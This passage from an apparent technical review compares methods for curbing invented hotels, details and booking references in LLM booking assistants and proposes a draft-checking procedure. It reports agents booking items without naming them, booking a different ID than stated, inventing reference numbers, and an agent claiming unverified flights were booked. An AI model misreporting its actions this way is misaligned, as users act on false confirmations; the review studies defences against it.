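The most common factuality failure, at 56% of 280 cases, was booking a hotel or attraction without first telling the user its name. In another 11%, the agent booked an item with a different ID from the one it had stated. These failures involve real records, so a tool that accepts only valid bookings wouldn't prevent them. The rules also mainly cover what the agent books and charges, so they could miss an invented hotel that it recommends but never books.

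### Hints about what a reply should contain

*Synergizing In-context Learning with Hints for End-to-end Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Saley, Das and colleagues, 2024) presents SyncTOD, a system that adds hints about the reply to the language model's prompt. Small helper models, trained on example conversations, predict which types of entity the reply should contain and whether it should end the conversation. A third hint sets a maximum length. The hints are written as rules, such as an instruction to include only a hotel name and a price.

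The hints also help select two example conversations for the prompt. On MultiWOZ, the system retrieves 30 examples that resemble the user's latest message and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × (1 if both replies end the conversation or neither does, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (shared entity types / all entity types in either reply)

Suppose the predicted types are hotel name and price, and the conversation should continue. An example whose reply continues the conversation and gives a hotel name and area shares one of the three types found across the two sets, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.67. An example that also continues the conversation but gives only a phone number shares none and scores 0.5, so the system ranks the first example higher.

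On MultiWOZ 2.1, SyncTOD raised entity F1 from 40.25 to 52.99 for ChatGPT and from 36.47 to 54.99 for GPT-4, compared with prompts that always used the same examples. Without the hint about entity types, ChatGPT's score fell to 41.85. Removing either of the other hints lowered it by less than four points.

These results don't show that SyncTOD prevents invented venues. Replies score higher on Entity F1 when they resemble the human clerk's, and much of the gain probably comes from naming a venue only when the clerk did. In one example, a user asks for British food and the database lists six suitable restaurants. GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt names two of them with their addresses, while GPT-4 with SyncTOD asks about price or area, much as the clerk did. With ChatGPT, SyncTOD replies contained 2.1 entities on average, compared with 2.9 when the prompt had retrieved examples but no hints. Naming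 fewer venues leaves fewer chances to invent one, but an invented hotel name still satisfies a rule that calls for a hotel name.

Saley and colleagues asked two people to rate how consistent replies were with the conversation and the database. On MultiWOZ, the GPT-4 version averaged 4.74 out of 5, above the human clerks' 4.51. However, the raters saw only a small sample and didn't count invented names, and the study had no direct measure of hallucination.

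Using an entity-type predictor requires extra training and makes some replies less helpful. Training took around ten hours, and the predictor's F1 on MultiWOZ was only 0.68. If the predictor wrongly leaves out "hotel name", the prompt forbids the model from giving the user the name they need.

### Choosing the prompt or the whole reply by rule

In *Dynamic Prompting*, Nehring, Juneja and colleagues (2024) use the number of database matches to choose the model's instructions. A trained program first extracts the user's intent and slot values, and another program queries the restaurant table. If there are five or more matches, the prompt tells GPT-3.5 to ask for missing details. If there are one to four, it tells the model to describe the options. If there are none, it tells the model to say so and suggest a different food, area or price. The model still writes the reply freely.

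Two annotators judged 81% of the MultiWOZ restaurant dialogues successful, and 94% when the system was given the correct slot values. The paper calls the system "resistant to hallucinations" but gives no hallucination rate, and its examples include unsupported content. In one, a user asks for Venetian food in the centre, and the prompt shows zero matches. GPT-3.5 apologises, then suggests Italian, seafood or Mediterranean food, "which are commonly found in the centre". That may be true of Cambridge, but the search result contained nothing about other kinds of food.

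The system also invented booking references. Its booking prompt required a reference number but didn't contain one, so the model could comply only by making one up. When the researchers added real numbers to ten prompts, the fake ones disappeared. Ten is a small sample, since even a 25% failure rate would produce no failures in ten attempts about 6% of the time. But the fix makes sense and takes little effort. Nehring and colleagues would have to do more work in other domains, because each one needs its own rules and prompts.

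CoDial, by Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues (2025), controls the conversation more tightly. A designer draws a dialogue flow, a diagram of what the system should ask, look up and say at each step. A language model turns the diagram into a program, which people can read and correct. During a conversation, a model extracts the slot values, the program selects the next action, and the user receives a template such as "Your taxi is booked with reference number [ref_no]". If none of the program's rules applies, the model selects one of the available actions.

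A template filled from a database record can't name an invented venue such as Elm Court. But the model still extracts the slot values, and an error in one can lead to a search for the wrong hotel or appear in the reply if the template repeats that value. On MultiWOZ 2.2, with GPT-4o-mini running the conversations, the Success rate was 54.6%, and it rose to 75.3% when the system received the correct dialogue state. Shayanfar and colleagues argue that the fixed flow and templates make hallucination less likely. This is reasonable, but they didn't measure it, and the Inform and Success metrics can both miss an invented name.

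The conversations themselves cost only $1.63 per 1,000 with a Qwen model on STAR, another collection of task-oriented dialogues. However, the system re-extracts every slot at every turn, which can slow down long flows. It also follows only one flow at a time, so users who want both a hotel and a taxi are harder for it to serve. Its Success rate was 77.6% in MultiWOZ conversations that stayed within a single domain.

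### Checking the draft before sending it

A program can also let the model write freely and inspect the result. The following procedure combines a name lookup with a check of the details:

1. Extract every venue name from the draft, along with everything the draft claims about that venue.
2. Look up each name in the database, allowing for known spelling variants. If the draft offers a venue that has no record, reject the draft.
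3. Compare the record with the user's request. Reject a venue that doesn't match unless the draft presents it as an alternative.
4. Compare each claimed detail with the record. Reject any detail that the record contradicts or doesn't contain.
5. Compare any claim about the search itself, such as "nothing matches", with the query result.
6. If the draft fails, give the model the list of errors and the relevant records, and ask for a new draft. Check that one too.
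7. If the second draft fails, send a fixed reply that names no venue.

Suppose a user wants a cheap hotel in the south. The query returns nothing, and the model drafts, "Elm Court is a cheap hotel in the south. Alternatively, Alder House is a cheap hotel in the centre."

Elm Court has no record, so it fails step 2. Alder House has a record and appears as an alternative, so it passes steps 2 and 3. Its price is right, but its area is north, so it fails step 4. The program returns both errors to the model along with the record for Alder House. The model then writes, "I have no cheap hotels in the south. Alder House is cheap, but it's in the north." The empty query result supports the first sentence and the record supports the second, so the program sends the reply.

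If the model had instead repeated Elm Court, the user would have received something like "I couldn't find a match. Would you like to change the area or the price?" This reply is safe but less helpful, because it doesn't mention Alder House.

**Spelling variants** can make the program reject good replies. In the tests of Dynamic Prompting, the database stored names in lower case and postcodes in the form "cb17aa", while GPT-3.5 corrected the capitals and spacing, which an exact comparison would have treated as errors. The program should ignore capitals, spaces and punctuation, and keep a list of accepted variants such as "guesthouse" and "guest house". Accepting any similar name is riskier, because "Belle Hotel" could be a misspelling of Bell Hotel or a different hotel. If the name is close to exactly one record and all the other details agree, the program can use the record's spelling. Otherwise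 it should ask for a new draft.

**Real but unlisted venues** should fail the check if the assistant recommends them, but banning every unlisted name would also block honest replies. The assistant needs to be able to tell a user that it has no listing for the restaurant they named, or confirm a taxi from a pub that isn't in the database. The program therefore has to distinguish names the assistant recommends from names it repeats from the user, which a simple lookup can't do.

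**False details about listed venues** are harder to catch because the program must extract the claims as well as the names. It can easily compare "in the centre" with an area column, but it can't verify "a short walk from the river" unless the database includes locations. Under step 4, it should reject a claim it can't verify, even if the claim is true. Strict checking will therefore make replies plainer. Labruna and colleagues suggest using their solver to report specific errors, which could guide the new draft.

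Bookings need a separate check from the name lookup. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told its user two flights were booked and added them to a calendar, although it had never verified the booking. The flights could have passed a name lookup, so to catch the unverified claim, a program would have had to look for a confirmed booking in the airline's response before sending the message.

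No study has measured how well the full procedure works in a booking assistant, but TeQHallu, the detector that checks claims with database queries, gives some idea of the errors to expect. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Vukovic and colleagues obtained these results on RAGTruth:

| Type of text | Flagged texts that really contained a hallucination | Hallucinated texts that the detector flagged |
|---|---|---|
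| Descriptions of businesses | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| Summaries | 55.5% | 84.3% |
| Answers to questions | 42.8% | 92.5% |

The business descriptions are the closest to hotel recommendations. If a company had used the detector to block them, 13% of the blocked texts would have contained no hallucinations, and 10% of the hallucinated ones would have got through. For answers to questions, more than half of the blocked texts would have contained no hallucinations. A booking service should do better on names because it already has a database to check them against.

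Asking for a second draft reduces the number of refusals. If 20% of drafts failed and each attempt were independent, both drafts would fail 4% of the time. Attempts at the same request probably aren't independent, since whatever led the model to write "Elm Court" once may do so again. The list of errors should help, and a prompt like the Guided-Retry of Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues may help too.

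The lookup takes very little time. Most of the delay comes from extracting the claims, if a language model does that, and from writing and checking a second draft. The assistant also can't show its reply word by word as the model writes it, because the user might read "Elm Court" before the program has looked it up.
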